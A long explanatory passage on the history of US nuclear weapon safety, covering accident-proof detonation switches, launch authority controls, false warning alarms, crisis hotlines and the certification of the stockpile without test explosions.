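That is about 1.1 in 100,000, or eleven times the limit, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the shared cause. Engineers could not learn from ordinary testing that 1 percent of failures had a shared cause, because the part fails only once in a thousand accidents and they would have to see about a hundred failures to expect one of that kind.

Shared failures limit how much better switches help. If each switch failed only once in 10,000 accidents, two independent ones would be a hundred times safer than before. If 1 percent of failures were still shared, the pair would be only about eleven times safer, and the chance of both failing would be back to about one in a million. The problem is worse in normal conditions. If 1 percent of each switch's failures came from something that made all three fail together, the chance of all three failing would be about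 one in 100,000, roughly 10,000 times the limit.

Designers therefore try to use two different kinds of strong link, and ideally a separate weak link for each. Plummer and Greenwood say this was not always done, partly because there was too little room in the warhead. A fire is also a shared cause of failure, since it attacks both strong links at once. In a long fire, the one-in-a-million claim depends on confidence that the weak link has already failed, rather than on multiplying the failure probabilities of two switches.

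Weaver writes that a properly built ENDS weapon can meet Walske's limits in any kind of accident. Drell's panel accepted that tests and analysis gave confidence in the one-in-a-thousand figure for a single strong link over a very broad range of accidents, but it considered it "physically impossible to confirm quantitatively" that a whole weapon met the one-in-a-million standard in every contingency. The panel's view fits the arithmetic better. Engineers can show that ENDS removes the known paths by which stray energy would reach the detonators, which is a large improvement over the old switches. But the exact number still depends on a judgment that they have found the important shared causes of failure.

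### The Fowler letter

By the end of 1973 Bob Peurifoy, Sandia's new director of weapon development, had concluded that the bombs carried by aircraft were the most dangerous part of the stockpile, and he wanted to fit ENDS to the older ones. The first resistance came from inside Sandia. His superior, Glenn Fowler, had the plan presented to the laboratory's top managers in February 1974. Two vice presidents argued that it would suggest Sandia had been imperfect, that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, and that the money would be better spent on research. The other managers went along with them.

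Fowler and Peurifoy then briefed Ernest Graves, the general who oversaw the government's weapons laboratories, and got little response. On 15 November 1974 Fowler put their concerns in writing. He proposed retiring or refitting seven types of weapon over the next ten years, and replacing four others with new ones that had modern safety systems. Until then, he wanted the secretary of defense to know the risks of keeping the old weapons on aircraft ready for immediate take-off. He recommended limiting this practice to missions "absolutely required for national security reasons".

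Graves visited Sandia with Donald Cotter, a former Sandia manager who now chaired the Pentagon committee that dealt with the laboratories. Spray gave them the burned board briefing. Stevens reports that they were so angry their comments "defied reason". According to the National Security Archive, they took the briefing as a challenge to their management of the stockpile.

Officials responded mainly by asking for detailed studies of each weapon, which Stevens regarded as a way of delaying. But he praises the technical quality of the joint review of the entire stockpile that the two departments began in May 1975. The first bomb with ENDS, a version of the B61, entered service in 1977, but the government did not begin modifying older weapons until 1984. The next year, a presidential task group called the delay "distressing" because the technical means had existed since 1973.

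The military had reasons for moving slowly. Officers still worried that an extra switch might stop a weapon from working in a war. Keeping bombers loaded allowed some to take off before an attack destroyed them, so restricting the practice would reduce readiness. Refitting was also expensive. Almost every weapon of the 1970s needed some alteration, and Plummer and Greenwood note that the older ones had little or no room for strong links. Drell's panel called ENDS relatively simple and inexpensive, which was probably true of a new design but much less so of a warhead with little or no spare room. The money could instead have bought new weapons, which the Cold War gave commanders a strong reason to prefer.

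Some pride was hurt as well. Sandia's engineers had earlier promoted sensors that kept a warhead from arming until it was in flight. They called them "goofproofers", and Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof-off" personnel.

The new weapons did not arrive fast enough, and the old ones stayed in service. This weakened the argument for waiting for replacements, which sounds the most reasonable because few people want to rebuild a bomb that will be retired in a few years. An engineer who accepts a risk for three years while waiting for a replacement may end up accepting it for fifteen, even though nobody decided that fifteen years was acceptable.

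### The W69 and the Drell panel

The longest dispute concerned the W69, the warhead of a short-range missile carried by B-52 bombers, which did not have ENDS. Engineers raised concerns repeatedly from 1974 onwards. They feared that a fire could start when crews ran the engines of loaded bombers during drills, or that another aircraft could crash into bombers parked near a runway. Either accident could scatter plutonium and might even cause a nuclear explosion.

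For years, senior officials at the Pentagon and the Energy Department avoided the questions. In 1988 a review for the Energy Department, led by Gordon Moe, found that attention to safety had "waned". Then Senator John Glenn took an interest, the directors of the weapons laboratories testified to Congress, and the *Washington Post* published the story. In June 1990 Defense Secretary Richard Cheney announced that the missile would be removed from bombers on alert, and by the end of the year he had permanently banned loading it on them in peacetime. No accident with the W69 had prompted these decisions. The engineers had been making the technical case for sixteen years, but officials acted only after people outside the weapons programme heard it.

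Congress had meanwhile asked Drell, Foster and Townes for an independent review. Their report, published that December, twenty-two years after Walske's letter, found that 52 percent of the stockpile had ENDS and that the rest did not meet the established safety criteria. The panel saw no technical reason for further delay. It also objected to keeping weapons like the W69 in reserve, because crews would load them onto aircraft under the great stress of a crisis.

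Only a quarter of the stockpile had insensitive high explosive, which is much harder to set off by accident. Conventional explosive can detonate on hitting something at about 100 miles an hour, while the insensitive kind needs more than 1,000. Insensitive explosive mainly prevents contamination accidents. But it holds about a third less energy per pound, so the warhead has to be larger and heavier.

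The Navy had faced that choice in 1983 with the W88, a warhead for its new Trident II submarine missile. Using insensitive explosive would have meant modestly less powerful warheads, about 10 percent less range, or seven warheads on a missile instead of eight. The Navy chose conventional explosive. Officials believed the safety benefit was too small to matter, because the Navy handled its missiles in isolated places and then kept them at sea.

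But the warheads sat in a ring around the missile's third-stage rocket motor, which used a propellant that could detonate. If it detonated while a crew was loading the missile, fragments might hit a warhead in several places at once. One-point safety does not guarantee protection against that. The panel could not say how likely such an accident was, because the data did not exist. A safer propellant in that stage would have reduced the missile's range by less than 4 percent. The Navy could also have removed the danger during loading by attaching the warheads after the missile was in its launch tube.

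To keep such questions from going unanswered, the panel proposed a "red team" for every weapon, made up of people who had not helped to develop it, to look for accidents the designers had missed. If the red team and the designers could not agree, the team could take the matter as high as the secretaries of defense and energy. The panel also wanted designers to have to show that a weapon was safe, instead of critics having to show that it was dangerous.

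### What is publicly known of today's stockpile

Plummer and Greenwood reported in 1998 that the oldest American weapons still had no strong links that responded to a unique signal. In 2012, Wolfgang wrote that all modern weapon systems in the stockpile followed the ENDS principles. Both accounts come from Sandia engineers. Drell's panel put its assessment of individual weapons in a classified section, so outsiders cannot check how well each one meets Walske's limits. A weapon can also follow the ENDS principles without meeting those limits, as the hot spots in the first ENDS weapons showed.

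Independent specialists seem fairly comfortable with the safety of existing warheads. Most participants at a 2012 workshop held by the American Association for the Advancement of Science and the Union of Concerned Scientists were not greatly worried about it, and were more concerned about cost, command and control, and threats to security.

Improvements now come mainly when the government refurbishes a weapon. Weaver reports that the B61-12 bomb was to get new strong links and weak links, but that planners dropped more substantial safety proposals because of cost and development time. He also reports that when Sandia returned to designing a refurbished warhead in the 2000s, after a gap of more than a decade, new engineers had to track down the reasons for earlier design choices because many of the people who had made them were gone.

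He would like the United States to share more of its safety methods with other nuclear-armed states, including India and Pakistan. He mentions the risk that safer designs could also make an adversary's weapons more ready for use, as sealed pits did for American ones.

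## Controls on launch authority and responses to false warnings

ENDS protects a warhead from fire and stray current, but not from a person who sends the correct signals. Someone might launch a weapon without authority, or a leader with authority might launch one because of a false alarm. The remedies for these two dangers conflict. Codes and cross-checks make an unauthorized launch harder, but they take time, and a government under attack would have only minutes to find out whether the alarm was real.

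### The two-person rule

Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961) treated deliberate unauthorized use as a separate hazard from accidents and honest mistakes. It covered crews who believed faulty local intelligence or misjudged a nearby nuclear accident, as well as saboteurs, people suffering from psychosis, and the seizure of American weapons stationed with allied forces. The danger had grown over the previous year because the United States now kept large numbers of weapons ready to use within minutes.

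The main defence was the two-person rule, which forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon. Each person is there partly to stop the other. Safety specialists also thought bombs were too easy to arm in flight. According to the National Security Archive, they wanted bombers to have a second cockpit switch, mounted apart from the first, so that another crew member had to confirm the release. In a Minuteman launch centre, two officers have to turn their keys together at switches too far apart for one person to reach both, and a second centre normally has to agree.

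Two officers are not fully independent safeguards, because they sit in the same bunker, hear the same false report, and may persuade or threaten each other. The Sandia engineers also warned that existing rules might work less well against someone who wanted a detonation than against someone who made a mistake.

The rule also depends on people following procedures. In August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, according to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, a fact sheet from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group that wants missiles taken off high alert. Nobody made the required checks for live warheads, and for 36 hours nobody in the Air Force realised the weapons were missing. In 2003, half of the Air Force's nuclear units failed their safety and security inspections, although they knew the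 inspectors were coming.

Equipment faults can weaken the rule too. In October 2010, a launch centre in Wyoming lost contact with its fifty Minuteman missiles for nearly an hour because someone had installed a circuit card improperly. The Air Force said it could still monitor the missiles' security. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, was more concerned that the launch centres could no longer detect and cancel an unauthorized launch.

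An American president can order a nuclear attack alone. Officers check that the order is authentic, but nobody else has to agree with it.

### Permissive action links

Intruders can overpower guards, and guards can change sides, so a permissive action link (PAL) puts the obstacle to unauthorized use inside the weapon. Stevens traces the idea to a switch that Don Wilkes, a Sandia engineer, invented for another purpose. Sensors could keep a missile warhead from arming until it was in flight, but a demolition charge stays where soldiers put it, so Wilkes's switch closed only after receiving a series of electrical pulses from outside the weapon.

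Harold Agnew of Los Alamos heard about the switch at a routine briefing in 1960. That December he toured NATO countries with members of Congress who were worried about who really had custody of the American weapons there. He realised that a coded switch could keep anyone from using a weapon without the code. At the time, troops about to lose a storage site to an enemy were supposed to blow up the weapons with charges fastened to the outside. This required warning and a loyal crew, and it could scatter plutonium over the surrounding area.

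*Building the Bombs* (Loeber, 2002) describes a typical permissive action link (PAL) as a motor-driven switch that blocks the arming signal until someone enters the right code on a controller outside the weapon. The president's order passes down the chain of command to an officer, who has the code entered. Current versions lock after a set number of wrong attempts. If a code had six digits and the device locked after five attempts, a person guessing at random would have five chances in a million of opening it. Without that limit, the person could try all million combinations.

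The Air Force received the first PALs in 1961, for its Jupiter missiles. President Kennedy's order for weapons in NATO commands, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), covered those held by American forces as well as those assigned to allies. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) records that the work had the highest national priority by March 1963.

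The armed services were less enthusiastic. Three high-level committees had studied the question in 1961 and early 1962, and Stevens recalls that some of them rejected coded devices altogether because their members thought physical security was enough. The services also insisted on changing the name from "Prescribed Action Link" to "Permissive Action Link", perhaps because "permissive" suggested releasing a weapon rather than withholding it.

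The argument over words reflected a practical worry that a weapon needing a code from Washington would be useless if Washington were destroyed or the radio failed. The Sandia engineers had raised a related concern in 1961, warning that an enemy who interfered with the control system might disable a significant part of the American arsenal.

These objections carried more weight for missiles in silos at home than for weapons in Europe. The weapons in Europe were close to the front, on bases shared with foreign troops, so a lock was plainly useful. The missiles at home were harder to seize. In August 1963 officials were still waiting for a feasibility report before deciding whether to put PALs on Minuteman, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963).

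Launch authority was hardest to control on submarines. On surface ships, the Navy had long let the local commander hold a removable part of each nuclear weapon until he decided to fire. Stevens considered this intolerable for submarine missiles because it would slow their use. Thieves would have difficulty getting to a submarine at sea, but its own government may also have difficulty contacting it, and the crew may have to retaliate after an attack has killed the people who hold the codes. The Navy therefore relied on launch procedures that required several crew members, and did not finish adding coded controls to its Trident submarines until 1997. British submarine crews can fire without a code from London.

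Crews could also give up a safeguard early for the sake of readiness. The first ENDS bomb went on alert in Europe aboard F-4 fighters that were too old to send the bomb's unique signal in flight. So the Air Force chose to bypass the strong link, one of the bomb's two main safety devices, when it loaded the bomb, and the aircraft stood on alert in peacetime without that protection. Stevens argued that the loading crew should send the signal later, when it entered the PAL code.

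### How Sandia attacked its own devices

Sandia needed to know whether a permissive action link (PAL) would work before anyone stole a weapon, so it appointed "blackhats" to try to defeat the devices that its "whitehats" designed. National Security Agency specialists spent about two weeks trying to discover the code of an early PAL and failed. John Kane, who worked in the same Sandia division as the PAL's designer, was not convinced that it was secure, and he kept looking until he found a weakness.

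The specialists' failure to defeat the lock had been poor evidence that it was secure. Kane was hardly an independent tester, but he knew this kind of switch very well, and Stevens suspected that this knowledge might matter more than independence.

In 1963 Sandia set up a division for this work under Gus Simmons and hired two outside firms. Weapon engineers normally tested a part against a written specification, but these teams had none because nobody had defined the threats or what a weapon should do in response. The projects ended in 1965 without a customer and Sandia disbanded the team.

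Two decades later, Sandia engineers studied whether someone could hide sabotage in software. One of them, Jim Gosler, wrote a program, announced that it contained a harmful routine and challenged teams to find it. The teams failed, even though they knew there was something to find, which a real inspector would not know. Gosler then made the routine run during a briefing for Sandia's senior managers. Stevens concluded that the laboratory could not rely on software, with very high confidence, to keep a weapon safe or locked.

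### Faults in Polaris and Pershing II

Reviewers also found weaknesses in complete missile systems before any incident exposed them. Each military service had a safety committee that included one civilian, from the Atomic Energy Commission or its successors. Members who lost a vote could attach a minority opinion to the committee's report, and did so about fifty times between 1960 and 1975. Civilian members submitted more than 90 percent of these opinions, sometimes with military colleagues.

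One opinion, from 1970, concerned the Polaris A3 submarine missile, which reviewers feared a knowledgeable crew member could launch without authority. The Navy proposed some corrections, and two military members withdrew their support for the opinion. The civilian, Dick Shay, thought the corrections were inadequate and persisted alone until his superiors arranged for him to brief Walske at the Pentagon. The Navy eventually had to change equipment and procedures throughout the fleet, which cost millions of dollars.

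The Pershing II, an Army missile intended for Europe, raised a similar concern in the early 1980s. Many of the failures in exercises with the previous model had been caused by human errors during countdowns. The Army wanted crews to practise on missiles with real warheads and stop one second before launch. The PAL would have stayed locked, but Stevens still thought the idea absurd. The safety committee rejected his objection by five votes to two. The missile's first stage did have a separate safety device that worked only on a coded signal, a solution the National Security Archive credits to an Army captain.

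Nobody can know whether either weakness would have led to a launch. Shay won his case without an accident to point to. The engineers worried about the W69 took sixteen years to do the same. Shay had a formal right to dissent and could demonstrate the fault, and Walske was willing to overrule the Navy.

### From the sensor to the leader

A false alarm could start a war even if everyone follows the rules. An American warning usually begins with satellites, which pick up the heat of a rocket's exhaust soon after launch. Radars detect the missile later, once it rises above their horizon. Officers at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks, judge whether the data are credible and confer with other command posts. If the threat still looks real, they bring in the president, who hears the options and decides how to respond.

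A missile launched from land takes about thirty minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. One launched from a submarine near the coast could arrive in ten or fifteen. Assessing the warning and sending out orders take up part of that time. A president who wanted to launch silo-based missiles before an attack destroyed them might therefore have less than ten minutes to decide, and could not recall the missiles once they were launched.

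How far should a leader believe an alarm? Suppose that in quiet times the chance of a real attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000. The sensors would detect 99 percent of real attacks, but on one day in 1,000 they also produce a convincing false alarm. These numbers are invented, but they show the problem. The chance that an alarm is real is:

(0.99 × 1/100,000) ÷ (0.99 × 1/100,000 + 1/1,000) ≈ 1%

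In a crisis, the leader might put the chance of an attack that day at 1 in 100. The same alarm would then be much more believable:

(0.99 × 1/100) ÷ (0.99 × 1/100 + 0.99 × 1/1,000) ≈ 91%

If a warning from one system made the probability of a real attack 91 percent, a second, independent system of the same quality that showed no attack would lower it to about 9 percent. Warning officers therefore look for confirmation from both satellites and radar.

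Confirmation from a second system is worth much less if both systems share a weak point. On 24 November 1961, Strategic Air Command lost contact with the warning radar at Thule and found that its line to NORAD was dead as well. Officers thought it unlikely that both had failed by chance, so they ordered the whole alert force to prepare for take-off. A single failed telephone switch in Colorado had cut both connections. AT&T had assured the government that the circuits had backups, but they did not. The crew of a bomber circling over Thule radioed the station and found that it was still there.

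### Four false alarms

| Alarm | Cause | Minutes available | What stopped escalation | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 9 November 1979 | Training tape in a live computer | Up to 30 | No sign of an attack in satellite data | Separate test facility |
| United States, 3 and 6 June 1980 | Failed computer chip | 10 to 30 | No further signs of an attack from warning systems | Better error checks |
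| Soviet Union, 26 September 1983 | Sunlight reflected from clouds | Up to 30 | Duty officer's judgment | More cross-checking of satellite data |
| Russia, 25 January 1995 | Norwegian research rocket | About 10 | No other launches in satellite data | Plan for a shared warning centre, which never opened |

In 1979 a technician mistakenly loaded a training tape into an operational NORAD computer. The screens showed a large Soviet attack of the kind operators had trained to expect. Missile crews went on their highest alert, and the president's emergency command plane took off without President Carter. After six minutes, officers decided they did not need to act immediately, because the satellites had not confirmed the attack.

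A week later, the State Department adviser Marshall Shulman wrote that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him. Senators Hart and Goldwater later counted 147 alarms in eighteen months, nearly two a week, that were serious enough for officers to consider whether an attack was possible. Frequent practice probably helped officers recognise false alarms, but it may also have taught them to expect every alarm to be false.

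After a simulated attack caused the 1979 false alarm, the Air Force built a separate test facility so that engineers could run simulations away from the computers watching for real attacks. The next false alarm, in June 1980, came from a faulty chip that put false numbers of missiles into warning messages. Bomber crews started their engines, but officers became suspicious because the displays at different command posts did not agree. Engineers then changed the messages and added checks to catch corrupted data.

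The Soviet alarm of 1983 came less than four weeks after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, killing almost 300 people. A satellite reported five American missiles, and the equipment appeared to be working. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that the United States would start a war with so few missiles. He told his commanders that it was a false alarm, though he could not yet be sure.

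Petrov kept a false warning from going further, but nobody knows what his superiors would have done with it, so the evidence does not establish the common claim that he prevented a nuclear war. The Union of Concerned Scientists gives two versions of his instructions, one requiring him to recommend a launch and the other to report an attack. A report would have gone to senior officers, who could still have waited for radar to confirm it.

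In 1995 Norway launched a rocket to study the northern lights. It had told Russia and other countries about the launch in advance, but the notice did not reach the right Russian officers. On radar, the rocket resembled a missile from an American submarine. President Boris Yeltsin activated the briefcase from which he could authorize a nuclear launch, while satellites monitoring the American missile fields detected no launches. Accounts differ on how close he came to acting. Relations with the United States were fairly good at the time, which made a surprise attack harder to believe.

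In 2000 the American and Russian presidents agreed to open a centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would share warning data, but the two governments never opened it. Officers there might have resolved a false alarm within minutes.

### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 an American U-2 reconnaissance plane photographed sites in Cuba where the Soviet Union was preparing to install about seventy nuclear missiles. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade and demanded the missiles' removal, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave way. Loeber attributes Khrushchev's decision to American strength. The United States had 200 intercontinental missiles and a huge bomber force, while the Soviet Union had fewer than fifty intercontinental missiles, all unprotected above ground.

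American superiority probably made Khrushchev cautious, but Kennedy also bargained with him, promising not to invade Cuba and privately agreeing to withdraw the Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Neither leader fully controlled his own forces. On 27 October Soviet officers in Cuba shot down a U-2 without Moscow's permission, and another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace. The same day, American crews dropped small explosive charges to make a Soviet submarine surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. A member of the submarine's crew later said that the captain had considered firing the torpedo before other officers calmed him, but other Soviet veterans have disputed this account.

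The following morning, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported that a missile would hit near Tampa, Florida, at 9:02. They had been running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a real satellite appeared over the horizon and confused them. NORAD learned that the report was false when 9:02 passed without an explosion.

The crisis had weakened the checks while making an attack more believable. Other radars that should have covered the same area were not operating, and the facility that normally told the operators about passing satellites was busy with other work because of the crisis. The alarm also showed that simulating an attack on live equipment could cause a false warning, seventeen years before the NORAD tape. It caused no damage and occurred in a week when officials had much else to study, and the Air Force built its separate test facility only after the second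 alarm.

### The hotline and the 1971 agreement

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. In June 1963 their governments agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow, known as the hotline. It used teleprinters instead of telephones, which gave each side time to translate and think. In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its neighbours, President Johnson used it to explain that American aircraft were flying to help a damaged US ship and did not intend to attack anyone.

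A hotline is useful only if leaders believe the messages they receive, and the players in Proud Prophet did not. If Johnson's message had arrived without other evidence that the ship was in trouble, Soviet officers might have wondered whether it was a trick.

The accident measures agreement of September 1971 was meant to give the United States and the Soviet Union, in advance, some of the information they would otherwise lack when judging a warning. Both countries promised to improve their safeguards against accidental and unauthorized use. Each also promised to tell the other immediately about an unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation, or about unidentified objects on its warning systems that could create a risk of war. They agreed to announce planned missile launches that would go beyond their own territory towards the other country. In 1988 they extended advance notice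 to all tests of intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles.

The agreements take few resources and don't require either government to give up a weapon. But they rely on people passing messages on, as the Norwegian launch showed. The 1971 agreement also didn't give either country a way to inspect the other's safeguards.

### The Soviet automatic system and the Indian misfire

The Soviet Union also prepared for an attack that killed its leaders before they could decide whether to retaliate. According to former Soviet officers, a system called Perimeter entered service in the mid-1980s. Leaders could switch it on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the high command, a small crew in a protected bunker could launch command rockets, which would fly over the country and radio firing orders to the surviving missiles. Most accounts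 say that Soviet officials considered a fully automatic version but left the final step to people.

Perimeter could make a false alarm less dangerous, because a leader confident that his forces would retaliate after his death would have less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. But it also moved the power to launch to a few junior officers and depended on sensors that nobody could test in a real nuclear attack. Too little is publicly known about its design to say whether it made the world safer on balance.

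India and Pakistan have much less time to judge a warning than the superpowers had. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a supersonic missile into Pakistan. It flew for about seven minutes, landed more than 100 kilometres inside the country and killed nobody. It carried no warhead, but Pakistani officers watching it on radar could not have known that.

India did not publicly acknowledge the mistake until two days later, although the two armies have a hotline. A 2005 agreement requires both countries to announce ballistic missile tests, but this was apparently a cruise missile, which the agreement does not cover. India blamed a failure to follow procedures and dismissed three officers. Pakistan asked for a joint investigation and did not get one, so it had to rely on India's account of the cause.

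Pakistan did not retaliate. The border was fairly quiet that month, so Pakistani officers had reason to suspect a mistake. If the same missile had arrived during the fighting of May 2025, they would have had much less reason to wait. The two armies' operations chiefs did use the hotline in that conflict, to arrange the ceasefire.

### Crisis channels and human control of launch

The American and Russian notification agreements have outlasted the treaties that limited the two countries' arsenals. Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last of those treaties, in February 2023, but said it would continue to give notice of missile launches under the 1988 agreement. New START expired in February 2026. The 1971 and 1988 agreements have no expiry date, though either government can withdraw.

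Channels between the United States and China are newer and less reliable. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. China did give the United States some notice before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024.

Governments have also begun to promise that people will control any nuclear launch. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping humans involved in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia joined neither statement, and neither had become a treaty by late 2026.

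The statement by the three Western governments covers more of the warning chain than the one by Biden and Xi, which applies only to the decision. A government could honour the Biden and Xi statement while using software to select what its leader saw. In 1979 and 1980, people made the decisions, but a computer had given them false information. Neither statement provides for inspections, and governments keep their warning systems secret, so an outsider would find it very hard to discover a violation.

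## Keeping weapons certified without test explosions

Launch controls keep people from using a weapon without authorization. Governments also want to know that a weapon would work if they ordered its use, even after decades in storage. Until 1992, the United States could settle doubts by exploding a weapon underground.

### Why the tests stopped

*Nuclear Weapons Technology 101 for Policy Wonks* (Goodwin, 2021) describes how crews tested weapons under the Nevada desert. They drilled a hole 600 to 2,200 feet deep, lowered the device and its instruments into it, and packed the hole above them. The instruments had to send their readings up cables before they were vaporised in the explosion. Crews later drilled back down for samples of melted rock and used the radioactive contents to determine the yield. Goodwin, who designed weapons at Los Alamos and Livermore and was responsible for five tests,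 calls this a "cut-and-try" method. Designers could find out that a weapon worked without fully understanding why.

By 1992 the Soviet Union had broken up, Russia was observing a moratorium on nuclear tests, and the United States had few new warheads to develop. Congress voted to allow up to fifteen more tests and then end testing. President George H. W. Bush disliked the restriction, but he signed the bill that October because it also paid for a giant particle accelerator in Texas. He lost the November election, and his successor, Bill Clinton, held none of the fifteen tests.

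The 1992 law forbade tests after September 1996 unless another country tested after that date. Several have, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025), so the ban has lapsed. The American moratorium has since depended on each president choosing to continue it.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, would turn that decision into an obligation. Clinton signed it, but the Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. The treaty takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and by August 2025, 35 had. The United States and China were among the nine that had not, and Russia had withdrawn its ratification in 2023.

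The treaty sets a "zero-yield" standard, which forbids any self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction. In a chain reaction, neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons. The reaction is supercritical if each generation has more neutrons than the last. If every 100 neutrons lead to 110 in the next generation, the number grows more than a hundredfold in fifty generations (1.1^50 ≈ 117). The treaty allows subcritical experiments, in which the reaction dies out. For example, if every 100 neutrons lead to only 90, about half a percent of the original number remain after fifty generations (0.9^50 ≈ 0.005).

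### The yearly cycle

In 1993 Clinton set the policy for stockpile stewardship, the programme that judges, without nuclear test explosions, whether American nuclear weapons still work and are safe. Each year, technicians withdraw a sample of weapons, take them apart and look for corrosion, cracks and other changes.

For many years, inspectors usually sampled about eleven weapons of each type a year. If 10 percent of a type share a fault that inspectors would recognise, the chance that none of the 22 weapons sampled over two years has it is 0.9^22, or about 10 percent, so the inspectors will probably find it. They would probably miss a fault shared by only 1 percent, because the chance that no sampled weapon has it is 0.99^22, or about 80 percent. Inspection is therefore much better at detecting ageing, which affects every weapon of a type, than at detecting rare manufacturing mistakes.

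Scientists also study how old or replaced parts would behave. In a hydrodynamic test, they implode a mock core made of a material that cannot sustain a chain reaction, and X-ray it as it collapses. Subcritical experiments in Nevada use real plutonium. The United States had carried out 34 under the moratorium by August 2025, and officials planned to reach three a year by the end of the decade.

The measurements go into computer codes that calculate the whole explosion. Scientists check a code by recalculating old tests and comparing the results with what the instruments recorded. A mismatch shows an error in the code or the data, but a match is weaker evidence that the code is right. Designers long used adjustable factors to make calculations agree with tests, so a code can reproduce an old explosion for the wrong reasons.

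Los Alamos and Livermore, which design the nuclear parts, review each other's work. Their directors, the director of Sandia, and the commander of US Strategic Command then send their assessments to the president and Congress through the secretaries of energy and defense. Goodman and Mallin, two former American officials, wrote in the *Foreign Service Journal* in 2026 that the laboratory directors had certified the stockpile every year since 1996.

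If the laboratories found a problem they could not resolve, the president could order a test. Preparations would take 24 to 36 months. According to a 2012 National Academies study, this delay is due more to environmental, health and safety rules than to the state of the equipment. A president could waive those rules by declaring a national emergency.

The whole process relies on data from the 1,054 tests that the United States carried out between 1945 and 1992. No comparable data exist for nuclear wars. Scientists can use a code checked against those tests to predict how a warhead would behave after it received the right signals, but not whether a president would send those signals or whether another government would believe a false alarm. Safety against accidents depends less on old test data than a warhead's performance does. Weaver explains that designers support the one-in-a-million claim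 with the built-in safeguards of ENDS and limited non-nuclear testing.

### Margins and uncertainties

The laboratories present much of their evidence through a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU), which Goodwin says Livermore developed. For each important step in the explosion, scientists estimate how well the weapon should perform and the level below which it would fail. The margin, M, is the distance between the two. The uncertainty, U, is how far those estimates might be wrong. The laboratories want

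M/U > 1

so that the weapon would still work if the estimates were off by the full amount of U.

One such step is boosting, in which deuterium and tritium gas in the core of a modern weapon fuses during the explosion and releases neutrons that split more of the plutonium. If the core releases too little energy, the weapon's second, much larger stage may fail. Tritium has a half-life of about 12 years, so crews have to replace it regularly.

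The numbers in this example are invented. A new weapon is expected to perform at 100 units and fails below 70, and each figure could be off by 10. After thirty years, ageing lowers the expected performance to 92, and scientists are less sure of that figure because no one has tested a weapon that old. Engineers then replace the gas more often, which brings the expected performance back to 100 but leaves the estimate just as uncertain.

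| State of the weapon | M | U | M/U |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 100 − 70 = 30 | 10 + 10 = 20 | 1.5 |
| After thirty years | 92 − 70 = 22 | 16 + 10 = 26 | 0.85 |
| With fresher gas | 100 − 70 = 30 | 16 + 10 = 26 | 1.15 |

The old weapon fails the check, although its expected performance is still well above the threshold. This result depends on adding the two uncertainties, which assumes that both estimates could be wrong by the full amount in the unfavourable direction at the same time. If scientists believe the errors are independent, they may instead combine the uncertainties as the square root of 16² + 10², which is about 19. The ratio then rises to about 1.17, and the weapon passes without any change to its gas.

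U can also be defined in different ways. If it is one standard deviation of a bell-shaped distribution, a weapon with a ratio of exactly one has about a 16 percent chance of failing, compared with about 2 percent if U is two standard deviations. A ratio is hard to interpret unless the laboratory says which definition it used.

Scientists at the laboratories that designed the weapons choose U, using experiments, repeated calculations and their own judgment. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the laboratories had not agreed on common definitions and methods for QMU. A National Academies panel later accepted the general approach but wanted the laboratories to explain more clearly how they arrived at their uncertainties, including the part based on expert judgment. Outsiders cannot easily check whether they have done so, because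 the figures for real warheads are secret.

Goodwin compares QMU with the safety factors engineers use for bridges. In 1987, about 300,000 people crowded onto the Golden Gate Bridge for its fiftieth anniversary, the largest load it had ever carried. The deck sagged seven feet in the middle, but the bridge held because its designers had allowed for more load than they expected.

Adding margin protects against a wrong number in the calculations, but may do nothing about an effect that nobody included, such as the lithium reaction that surprised the designers of Castle Bravo. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State had a margin against ordinary loads when it opened in 1940. Four months later, a moderate wind twisted the deck until it broke, because the designers had not calculated for that kind of motion. Engineers can at least watch how a bridge behaves under daily traffic, whereas no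 one has seen an American warhead explode since 1992.

### How long plutonium lasts

Much of the argument about U has concerned the plutonium cores. The United States stopped making them in quantity in 1989, when the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado halted production, so most are now about forty years old.

Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so only about 0.3 percent of it decays in a century. But each decaying atom emits a helium nucleus and knocks thousands of nearby atoms out of place. Most of those atoms return to their places, but the helium stays in the metal. Over decades this could change the metal's density or strength, and so how it behaves when the high explosive compresses it.

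To avoid waiting a century for an answer, scientists mixed ordinary weapon plutonium with some plutonium-238, which has a half-life of only 88 years. The mixture aged about sixteen times as fast. In 2006 JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, reviewed this work along with measurements from old cores. It concluded that most types of core would last at least 100 years, compared with earlier official estimates of 45 to 60 years, and that the laboratories had clear ways to deal with the others. In 2012 Livermore scientists reported no unexpected changes in samples with an equivalent age of about 150 years.

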